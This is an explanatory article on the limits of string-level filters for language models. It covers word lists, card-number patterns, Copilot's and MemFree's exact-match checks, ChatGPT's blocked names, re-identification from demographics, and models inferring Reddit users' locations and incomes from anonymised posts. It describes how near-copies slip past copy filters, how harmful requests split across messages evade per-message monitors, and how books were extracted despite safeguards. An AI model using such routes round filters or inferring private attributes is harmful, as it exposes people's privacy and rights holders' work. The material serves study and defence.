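# String-level filters and the harms that language models produce through inference

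## What a string filter checks and what a model can infer

A string-level filter compares the characters of a text with a word list, a pattern such as the layout of a card number, or a store of existing passages, and it blocks, masks or flags whatever matches. Such filters are older than language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary prose. Cloud companies still offer the filters alongside those models because they are fast and cheap to run, and because anyone can look up why a text failed.

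String filters can miss a conclusion that a text leads a reader to but never states. Inference harm is harm from such a conclusion. A model, or the person reading its answers, works out a private fact or a forbidden answer from several pieces of material, none of which contains it.

### Word lists, patterns and stored passages

The simplest string filter is a word list. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running language models, has a typical one. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can enter up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and the service blocks any prompt or response that contains an exact match. AWS suggests using the list to block profanity or the names of competitors. Microsoft has a similar list, also limited to 10,000 terms, for the models it hosts. Its service returns an error if the user's prompt contains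 a listed term and cuts off the model's answer if the answer contains one.

A pattern describes the shape of a string without fixing its characters. Programmers usually write it as a regular expression, a formula such as "four digits, a hyphen, four digits". The rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number* requires 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test, a checksum built into card numbers. The test doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine and adds everything up; the total must be a multiple of ten. About nine in ten random strings of digits fail, so the test excludes many order numbers and phone numbers. Patterns work well for sensitive data with a fixed shape, which people's names don't have. In Bedrock, only the patterns that customers write are pure string matching. The built-in detectors for names and addresses use machine learning, as AWS's *Remove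 PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* explains, because the same digits can be a user ID in one sentence and an encryption key in another.

The remaining kind of filter compares new text with stored text. The coding assistant Copilot checks stretches of about 150 characters against an index of public code on GitHub. Microsoft sells a check of model output against known song lyrics, news, recipes and code, with a limit of 11 words for lyrics and 200 characters for news. The news rule also covers passages "substantially similar" to the original, so the check isn't purely a string match. Like any filter that uses a stored index, it can only compare output with what the index contains. Its code index stops at 6 April 2023, so newer code passes.

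A developer can filter the user's input, the model's output, or the training data. Input and output filters act on one exchange at a time, and the developer can change them quickly. A filter on training data affects what the model knows, and correcting a mistake in it requires retraining the model.

### A note that names no city

A filter that deletes the names of cities, districts and streets from forum posts would not change this invented note from someone who has just moved house: "The flat is lovely. I can see the castle on its rock from the kitchen, the dog still hides from the daily gun, and the airport tram stops round the corner." Yet many readers will guess Edinburgh, and so will a language model. Many cities have a castle on a rock, several fire a daily gun (Rome and Cape Town do), and many run a tram to the airport, but it is hard to think of another city with all three.

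If the forum added "castle" to its list, the gun and the tram would still point to Edinburgh, and the filter would also damage posts that mention Newcastle or sandcastles. Software engineers call this kind of false match the Scunthorpe problem. *Why the internet doesn't like Scunthorpe* (The New Daily, 2018) recounts how the internet provider AOL refused accounts to residents of that English town in 1996 because of a few letters in the middle of its name. *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* (Language Log) describes a later case, in which a filter on trending topics held back the surname of Dominic Cummings, a British political adviser. Misspelt versions of his name trended instead, so the filter blocked an innocent word without keeping him out of the trending topics.

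The same mistake has removed millions of documents from training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of web pages that Google's researchers had used to train early language models. C4's makers had dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words first drawn up for a search engine's autocomplete, which cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 groups by topic, and only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The list also removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so the exact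 percentages may be off, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Developers have since found a better use for the word list, as a first pass that takes little computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep one hazardous subject out of a model's training data. Their filter let through any document with fewer than two listed terms, which cleared 91.58% of the main training set using only string lookups. In the final phase of training, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. When a trained classifier reviewed the documents the list had flagged, the figure fell to 4.96%, so the classifier judged nearly half of them harmless. Running it took under 1% of the computing used to train the model. This arrangement reduces over-blocking but not misses, because a document with fewer than two listed terms never reaches the classifier.

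### How harm gets past the list

Over-blocking at least draws complaints. A miss is quieter, and it can come about in more than one way.

Rewording is the simplest way for content to get past a string filter. A translation or close paraphrase keeps the content of a passage but shares few long strings with it. Dodge and colleagues noted that hateful text can also rely on innuendo and contain no words on a filter's blocklist. The next example, Copilot's check for copied code, shows how rewording affects exact matching.

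The writer of the Edinburgh note only implied the fact, so there was nothing to reword or delete. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example, in which GPT-4 placed a commuter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre particularly associated with that city. The later cases on anonymised posts, photographs and phone data are of the same type, as is the case of models that work out knowledge their developers had removed from the training data.

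Identifying details can also be spread across several posts. Suppose the new tenant mentions the castle in March, the gun in April and the tram in June. Each post fits many cities, and a careful human moderator who saw only one of them would find nothing to object to. Catching this requires a record of earlier posts, whereas a better reader could catch rewording from a single post. The problem matters most when someone splits a harmful task into questions that each look harmless alone. The cases of reported misuse, and of monitors that read many requests together, mainly concern this problem.

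### Records without names

Holders of medical data faced the same problem with tables decades ago. By the late 1990s most American states were collecting records of hospital stays, and many gave or sold copies to researchers and companies after removing patients' names and addresses. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) shows how the names could be restored. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and gender. Hospital records often included the last three too, so anyone with both files could match them and attach a diagnosis to a name.

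The match works when few people share a combination. Cambridge had 5 ZIP codes, so 2 genders and 365 birthdays over 100 years give 5 × 2 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. If voters were spread evenly across them, about 86% would share theirs with nobody. For the whole country, Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, gender and date of birth were likely to single out 87% of the population, or 216 million people. With the town in place of the ZIP code the figure was 53%, and with the county 18%. Golle repeated the exercise on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%, which is far below Sweeney's 87% but still most of the population.

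Sweeney calls such a combination a quasi-identifier, meaning a set of ordinary attributes that together identify one person, or nearly so. One of her examples is a man born in July 1954 with the ZIP code 60602. His record looks anonymous, but according to the census, this part of Chicago was mainly a retirement community, with fewer than 12 residents under 65. Inspecting the record alone could not reveal that it was identifying, because the census information is in another file. A list of fields to delete, like a list of words, doesn't account for such outside information.

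Researchers have identified real people this way. Sweeney's earliest example, according to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. In 2013, she and her team tried to identify volunteers who had posted their DNA data online without names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of 1,130 profiles gave all three attributes, and that the team named 241 of those, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as matches.

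The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that Sweeney's work is important but does not discredit de-identification as such. The argument has some merit, since the volunteers had left their full birth dates in the data and Sweeney's county figure shows how much a coarser location helps. But a data holder who coarsens the fields has to guess which other files a future reader will have.

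Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced in 2006, removes the need to guess. It doesn't list what to delete. It limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person's record, whatever else the reader knows. Take two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and a procedure $M$ that publishes an answer with some randomness in it. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible answers,

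$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, the published answer is almost as likely with one version of the record as with the other. In an old survey technique that achieves this, each respondent privately tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A person whose true answer is yes therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, about 1.1, and one reply can shift the odds on a person's true answer by at most a factor of three. The survey can still estimate the true share of yes answers, which is about $2y - 1/2$ if a fraction $y$ of all replies is yes. The coin tosses add noise to this estimate, which is a serious problem in small samples.

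The guarantee is hard to apply to prose because it covers what a person's record adds to a result, and the Edinburgh note is a person's own words, published in full. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) still apply the underlying idea to language models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They distinguish a forbidden output from a forbidden conclusion and propose a bound on how much a model's answers may help a reader reach the conclusion.

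### Classifiers, monitors and their scores

The usual step beyond string filters for text is a semantic classifier, a second model trained to judge what a text means or is for, whatever its wording. Bedrock offers these classifiers alongside its word list. AWS's *Create your guardrail* gives the example of a bank's assistant that can avoid the topic of illegal investment advice without anyone listing the words for it.

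Some tools, such as Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026), fall in between. Privacy Filter is a small model that uses the surrounding words to decide whether, say, a date identifies a private person. OpenAI reports that on a standard benchmark it found 98.04% of the personal details, and that 94.04% of what it marked was correct. But it still only marks spans to mask, in eight fixed categories such as names, phone numbers and addresses, and the Edinburgh note has no obvious span of that sort. OpenAI warns in its documentation against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymity, and adds that the model often preserves context that isn't strongly linked to a person.

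Developers also use classifiers as monitors, which check a model's traffic for misuse. A per-message monitor evaluates each message separately. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier messages or sessions and evaluates them together, so it may detect a harmful request that has been split across them.

Researchers score monitors with a few standard measures, and ten cases are enough to show them. Suppose a monitor gives each of ten conversations a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more suspicious:

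| Conversations | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five harmful | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Five harmless | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

If the operator flags everything above 0.5, the monitor catches four of the five harmful conversations, so its recall, the share of harmful conversations it flags, is 80%. It also flags one of the five harmless conversations, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. There are 25 such pairs here, and the harmful conversation scores higher in 22, so the AUC is 0.88.

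Far less than half of real traffic is harmful. If 10 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, the 0.5 threshold would catch 8 of them and flag 1,998 innocent ones.

Recall alone can make a filter look better than it is, since a list that blocks everything scores 100%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, used a word list compiled by hand, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The researchers aimed for 100% recall on 230 documents that they had labelled as depicting AI or other intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. Because they designed the list to catch those particular documents, its recall on unlabelled documents could well be lower. The list also caught technical documents and essays on software, biology and ecology.

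## Exact-match filters in GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Its training data included public code from GitHub, some of it under licences that restrict copying, and it occasionally reproduces passages of that code word for word. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation. In June 2022, GitHub gave users an option to block such copies with a 150-character check. The check ignored whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

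Later that year, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, asked whether such a filter keeps memorised text from users. With the filter on, Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake in its usual form, but it still produced memorised code with superficial changes.

Copilot also produced near-copies from unaltered prompts. Given passages that occur many times in public files, it continued them with small errors, such as a wrong capital letter, and the results passed the filter. Some differed from the original only in whitespace, which the filter was supposed to ignore. The researchers attribute this to the model using spaces where the original had tabs, and report that they could verify this on the Quake function.

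### MemFree and its Bloom filter

GitHub had not published the exact mechanism of its filter, so Ippolito and colleagues built one they could inspect. A language model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The obvious filter checks the finished text against the training data and reruns the model if it matches. This filter fails when the model gives a memorised passage such a high probability that every attempt produces the same text. It also misses text that starts as a copy and then diverges.

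The MemFree filter checks each token before the model outputs it. It joins the proposed token to the tokens just before it to form an n-gram, which is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. If that n-gram occurs in the training data, MemFree sets the proposed token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

The researchers used runs of ten tokens, but this example uses four words for brevity. Suppose the training data contains "the cat sat on the mat" and the output so far is "the cat sat". The most likely next word is "on", but MemFree blocks it because it would complete a run found in the training data. The next most likely word might be "upon". Neither "the cat sat upon" nor any later run that includes "upon" is in the training data, so MemFree lets the model continue with "the mat".

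This requires a very fast lookup. The test models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB, and a searchable copy would take a lot of storage to keep alongside a model. Ippolito and colleagues instead used a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items have been added to it without keeping the items themselves. It consists of a long row of bits, all 0 at first, and a few hash functions, each of which turns any text into a position in the row. To store a run of tokens, the program sets the bits at that run's positions to 1. To look up a run, it reads the bits at that run's positions. If any of them is 0, the run was never stored, and if all of them are 1, the program treats the run as stored.

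No bit ever goes back to 0, so the filter cannot miss a run that it holds. It can make the opposite mistake. Other runs may between them have set every bit that a new run points to, and MemFree then blocks text that occurs nowhere in the stored data. The designer decides how often this happens. To store $N$ runs with a false-positive rate of $p$, the filter needs

$$m = \frac{-N\ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

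bits. At the 1% rate that the researchers used, this is about 9.6 bits per run, however long the run is. Every ten-token run in the Pile would take 40.5 GB, while the repeated ones fit into 1.6 GB. Storing only repeated runs is a sensible economy, since models are much more likely to memorise text that occurs many times, though it does leave a small gap in the guarantee. Lookups are quick: 10,000 of them took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

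### Near-copies that pass a perfect filter

The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of public models trained on the Pile. They gave each model the start of a passage from its training data and let it continue. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four occurred too rarely in the Pile for the filter to have stored them.

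MemFree almost fully met its designers' definition of success, but its output still contained copies that any reader would recognise. As in the cat example, one changed token makes the run new, and the memorised continuation is often still the most likely to come next. Most outputs of 50 tokens needed fewer than five changes. Without being prompted to disguise anything, the model would put "&" for "and", alter the punctuation or misspell a word, and then return to the original.

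To count near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score that researchers first devised for judging machine translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of *n*-word runs in the output that also occur in the original. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $b$ is 1 unless the output is shorter than the original, in which case it lowers the score. An identical text scores 1. The researchers called a continuation approximately memorised if it scored above 0.75. In models running without any filter, they found up to twice as many approximately memorised passages as verbatim ones. In the worst case, therefore, an exact-match filter would have let half of the memorised passages through.

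They chose the BLEU threshold of 0.75 by reading examples, and they warn that it may both over-count and under-count. It can under-count when a few changed words are spread through a passage. If the 5th, 15th, 25th, 35th and 45th words of a 50-word passage are replaced with words foreign to it, the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 45/50, 39/49, 33/48 and 27/47. BLEU is then about 0.73, so the passage falls below the threshold even though 90% of its words are unchanged.

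Exact matching also over-counts memorisation when the matches are short, because some text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had the open model OLMo 2 32B continue Wikipedia passages by ten tokens. It gave the exact continuation for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.84% of passages written after its training had ended, which it could not have memorised. About 24% of the apparent cases of memorisation at that length are therefore false positives. MemFree checks for matches of the same length, so some of what it blocks is probably ordinary phrasing.

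Ippolito and colleagues checked how many of the correct answers in standard language-model tests MemFree would have blocked. On most tests, only a percent or two of the ten-token runs matched the filter, hardly more than its false-positive rate. But 88.6% of the reference summaries of American bills contained at least one blocked run, sometimes just the title of a statute. In a Russian test, 43% of the runs matched the filter. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English and splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens of Russian can be a very short phrase.

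### What later work found

Researchers still compare new methods with MemFree, as in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), but its weaknesses remain. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) found that MemFree often only broke one long match into several shorter ones. In one news article, it changed "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" to "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season", which made the year wrong and left the copying obvious.

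*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bloom filter but drops the token-swapping. Its system, BloomScrub, looks up every run of 25 characters in the finished answer and merges overlapping matches into longer quotes. If any quote exceeds a set length, a language model rewrites the text with those quotes as a guide, and the system checks again. After several failed rounds, it can decline to answer.

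Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on a model that they had fine-tuned on news articles, which made copying common. About a fifth of the unfiltered answers contained a quote of more than 100 characters. BloomScrub removed nearly all of these, and when the system could also decline to answer, no quote of more than 50 characters remained. In one of the two news collections, the longest overlap with an original article fell from 314 characters to 164 with MemFree and to 50 with BloomScrub. Rewriting whole passages, as BloomScrub does, seems to work better than MemFree. However, the guarantee covers only verbatim quotes, and Zhang and colleagues call controlling non-literal copying an open problem.

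The gap between exact copies and near-copies can widen as models grow. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely a model is to continue a training passage with its true next 50 tokens, and counted the passages for which that probability was at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, 1.42% of passages met this threshold with an exact match, and at least 2.57% met it when up to five small edits were allowed. For *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages that met the threshold only when edits were allowed rose from 76 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 1,606 in the largest, which has ten times as many parameters. Typical edits were as small as a space beside a dash.

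Long reproductions are uncommon in ordinary use. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that everyday requests mostly produced short overlaps with text on the internet, with a few much longer ones. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that, in the worst case, 3.35% of ChatGPT's answers came close to copyleft code, whose licence requires derived works to carry the same licence. However, in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) deliberately extracted long, nearly word-for-word stretches of copyrighted books from commercial models of 2025 despite their safeguards, although most of their attempts yielded little.

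Code raises a harder problem than prose, because two programs can do the same thing with almost no text in common. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, had an AI coding agent run functions from the training data alongside a model's versions of them, on about ten inputs each, and compare what happened. They counted a function as memorised in this sense if three things held:

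- the two versions behaved alike on at least 80% of the inputs;
- their texts scored below Ippolito's 0.75;
- an earlier version of the model, from before that phase of training, did not reproduce the behaviour.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions qualified, depending on the model and the programming language. The sample favours functions with distinctive logic, so the rate for all code may differ. Text similarity missed over 90% of the functions that running the code flagged. Running the code took two minutes or more per function, far too slow for live suggestions. A language model acting as judge needed less computation and found 68% of the cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

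People have also begun to use low similarity as evidence in licence disputes. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, released a version rewritten with an AI agent, under a more permissive licence. When the original author objected, the maintainer cited a maximum similarity of 1.29% to the previous version. The score came from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout and so catches more than exact matching does. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had agents rewrite six other projects with access to the original code. Of 54 complete redesigns, 42 scored below 25%. In 7 of 18 combinations of agent and project, three identical runs produced scores both above and below 25%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the new code is independent, because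 agents with full access to the source often get one too.

### Copilot's filter today

GitHub has kept the 150-character check but changed what can happen after a match. Since August 2023, users have been able to allow matching suggestions and see which repositories contain the same code (GitHub, 2023). The current version also shows the licence if it finds one. When Copilot's cloud agent generates matching code, the match appears in the session log.

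Showing a notice is more forgiving than blocking a match, because a programmer can ignore a notice on a common idiom, whereas a block would remove a useful suggestion. Near-copies get no notice. GitHub says that under 1% of suggestions match code in its index. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and it can miss recent code because GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the user has edited.

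### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, then erase it and show an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect, and users soon found more. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the errors to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which programmers use to access its models, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT product and not the underlying model.

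The best-documented case involves Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed it. After he threatened to sue for defamation, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the statements. ChatGPT had also generated a false story about a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, with a citation to a newspaper article that didn't exist. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

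The other names are harder to explain. Guido Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority and, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), regularly tests privacy rules on himself. Zittrain studies internet governance. Nobody has offered a good reason for blocking David Faber's name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes a deletion request that OpenAI apparently met by blocklisting the person's name, and suggests that Faber's could be another such case. It also disputes the "we know why" in the Ars Technica headline, which is reasonable for most of the individual names, since OpenAI didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about them.

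OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. OpenAI fixed the error for that name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several other names still produced it.

While the filter was on, ChatGPT could not show users a false accusation containing Brian Hood's full name, however often the model generated one. But the filter did not correct the model, and the same accusation against "the mayor" that named his town would contain no blocked string. The Wall Street Journal noticed that the match was narrow enough for ChatGPT to answer questions about "David de Rothschild", although many people supposed that the block was for David Mayer de Rothschild, a film producer. He said he had made no request to OpenAI, so the block probably had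 nothing to do with him. Celia Lam, a media scholar, told the newspaper that removing a name isn't enough, because AI tools can piece together data about a person from scattered traces.

The filter also affected people who had no part in any dispute. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have sorted a class list with ChatGPT, and users could not ask about Turley's or Zittrain's published work. Ars Technica pointed out that a blocked name in a web page or image could cut off a user's session, which gives outsiders a way to disrupt the service. A string filter cannot distinguish between people named David Mayer. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to make shared names unique.

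### Where exact matching works well

Exact matching suits harms that depend on the exact characters, as with passwords but not names or stories. A password with one wrong letter doesn't work, so the near-copies that get past MemFree matter much less for secrets than for novels, unless a reader can easily undo the change. The same reasoning supports filters for fixed formats such as card numbers, and GitHub separately checks Copilot's suggestions for unique identifiers.

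Exact-match filters also have the advantage of needing little computation. At the speed Ippolito and colleagues measured, a lookup takes about five millionths of a second. An operator can add a new text to a Bloom filter without retraining the model, but removing one usually means rebuilding the filter, because several texts may share a bit. Ippolito and colleagues still recommend verbatim matching as an efficient test for obvious memorisation.

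An exact filter is also predictable. The same text gets the same result as long as the index doesn't change, so a company can specify in a contract what the filter will block. According to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, GitHub takes legal responsibility if someone claims that a Copilot suggestion infringes their intellectual property, but only if the customer has set the filter to block matches. The promise covers any suggestion, so GitHub appears to accept the legal risk of near-copies that its filter misses.

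## Personal attributes inferred from anonymised text

A reader can often work out someone's home city or income from a text that states neither. This is called attribute inference. The usual protection is an entity-removal tool. Like OpenAI's Privacy Filter, it uses a trained model to find and mask names, places, dates and similar items. It is more flexible than a string-level filter, but it also works by deleting mentions. Staab and colleagues measured how much protection this gives in the study that included the commuter whose "hook turn" pointed to Melbourne.

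### 520 Reddit profiles and nine models

Staab and colleagues drew a random sample of 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal information. For each profile they tried to determine eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, current location and place of birth. Because the data were personal, they did the labelling themselves, which took about 112 hours. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and for how hard the fact was to infer. For the two hardest levels, they could use a search engine.

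The researchers then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. Larger models did better, with the smallest Llama 2 model getting 51% right and the largest 66%. GPT-4 was least accurate on income (62.5%) and most accurate on sex (97.8%). It got 86.2% of locations right, although it had to name the place instead of picking from a list. The researchers estimate that a model does this work 240 times faster than a human profiler, at a hundredth of the cost.

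"Right" here means that the model agreed with a human labeller, who was also inferring. If the two shared a stereotype, a guess based on it would count as right. The labels seem fairly reliable. When a second person labelled about a quarter of the data, the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were reasonably sure of, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222. Some of its apparent mistakes may therefore be the labellers'. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because the models that the researchers could test could not continue the comments word for word, except for a few well-known jokes, web addresses and similar text.

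Safety training did little to stop the models from inferring personal attributes. Google's models refused most often, at 10.7% of requests. Many of those refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safeguard.

### What deleting the mentions achieved

Staab and colleagues tested anonymisation with Azure Language Service, a commercial tool from Microsoft. They set it to mask people, places, addresses, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money, along with words such as "husband", even where the tool was only 40% confident. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% on the original text to about 55% on the masked text, which is still high for text without any recognised place names. The model can still use clues that are not named entities, such as the intersection, commute and turn mentioned in the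 hook-turn comment.

The researchers also broke the results down by hardness for the five attributes the tool covers (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income). The percentages below are theirs, and the counts are calculated from their tally of labels.

| Hardness | Labels | Right on original text | Right on anonymised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plainly stated) | 187 | 159 (85.0%) | 82 (43.9%) |
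| 2 | 174 | 136 (78.2%) | 103 (59.2%) |
| 3 | 95 | 74 (77.9%) | 61 (64.2%) |
| 4 | 38 | 32 (84.2%) | 20 (52.6%) |
| 5 (hardest) | 13 | 9 (69.2%) | 8 (61.5%) |

This is roughly what we would expect from a tool that deletes mentions. When a user states a fact outright, the mention is the main evidence, and deleting it removes nearly half of the correct answers, but the tool has less to delete when the evidence is slang, a habit or local knowledge. Staab and colleagues illustrate the levels with invented comments modelled on real ones. In one, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at 6 years old. In a harder version, the writer was in first grade. A tool that masks dates and ages removes "1969" and "6 years old" but leaves "first grade", and any reader can supply the year of the moon landing unless the tool also masks the landing as an event.

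Level 4 breaks the trend. Many of its comments mention something, such as a local drink or event, that a person would have to look up but could then interpret with little reasoning. These clues are often names, which the tool catches. The hardest level has only 13 labels, so the drop from 69.2% to 61.5% is a net loss of one correct answer. The evidence for the trend therefore comes mainly from the first three levels, which have plenty of labels.

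Later work with a stronger reader found the same gap. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 675 court judgments and synthetic online texts that mention 1,712 people. It measured the share of facts that could be inferred about each person from the original text but not from the anonymised version. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reader, this protection rate fell as low as 33%, even where the anonymiser had masked over 90% of the identifying passages. Anonymisers built to protect one person, such as the applicant in a court case, left the other people in the text considerably more exposed.

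### How much of it is guessing

Someone who answers "male" for every user of a forum where 70% of users are men will be right 70% of the time without reading any posts. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, raised this objection about a different target, models trained on tables of personal records. Other researchers had reported using such models to recover a missing field in someone's record. Jayaraman and Evans compared these attacks with imputation, which fills a gap using the record's other fields and what is known about the population. On census data, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. The best attack, which also used population statistics, reached 83%, while the others did worse than always guessing the most common race.

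For text, the matching baseline is the accuracy of a guesser who knows the population but hasn't read the posts. Staab and colleagues tested a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, but on American census records, where GPT-4 clearly beat it. That result suggests that the model has learned which attributes tend to go together, but it doesn't show how much of the 85.5% accuracy on Reddit came from the comments.

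Always guessing the most common answer works better for some attributes than for others. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model guessed facts about Australians from the adverts they had seen. It got 41.18% of age groups right, while always guessing the most common group in the census got 20.84%. For employment, always guessing the most common status got 56.71%, because most people in the census data worked full-time. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be impressive for age but barely better than this baseline for employment. High accuracy can also mislead for sex, relationship status and broad income bands. It is much less likely to mislead for cities, because population figures alone would rarely identify the right one. Countries fall in between, because so many Reddit users are American.

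Jayaraman and Evans count it as a privacy risk if a model's knowledge of the population lets a stranger guess someone's ethnicity more accurately, whether or not the person's own record was in the training data. That seems right from the person's point of view. The baseline of informed guessing matters more for judging a filter, because a filter can only remove information that was in the text.

Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, built the baseline into a score. They asked a model how probable the true answer was, first without any text ($\pi$) and then with the anonymised text ($p$), and computed

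$$d=\frac{p-\pi}{1-\pi},$$

setting negative results to 0. Suppose the model gives a patient's true sex a probability of 0.5 without the text and 0.9 with it. The score is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the text has supplied 80% of what was missing for certainty. Even the starting value needs care. With two options and no text, a model's answer mostly depends on which option comes first, so Duong and colleagues averaged over both orders for their main results on sex.

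They then showed how a bad anonymiser can get a good score. They edited clinical case descriptions by swapping words that reveal the patient's sex for their opposites, such as "he" for "she", wherever an ordinary editor would have blanked them out. The model inferred the wrong sex for 74% of the patients, and this method got the best privacy score of all those compared on the same cases. But the text still contained the information. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769. Accuracy has the same flaw as a privacy measure, because a reader who is reliably wrong about a two-way question looks harmless. The problem is visible in the AUC, which was 0.18 for the swapped text, as far from the 0.5 expected from guessing as 0.82 is.

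### Rewriting the clues

Language models can also help to remove the clues that reveal personal attributes. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, paired two models in a loop. The first reads the text, infers whatever it can about the author and gives its reasons. The second cuts the passages behind those inferences or makes them vaguer. The loop repeats on the new version until the first model can infer nothing more or a set number of rounds has passed.

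They tested this on the 426 shortest profiles from the Reddit data, with GPT-4 as the final reader. It correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text and 66.3% from text anonymised by the Azure tool. After three rounds of anonymisation by GPT-4, the figure was 45.3%, and after five it was 41.6%. The inferences are essential to the method. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without them, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds with them.

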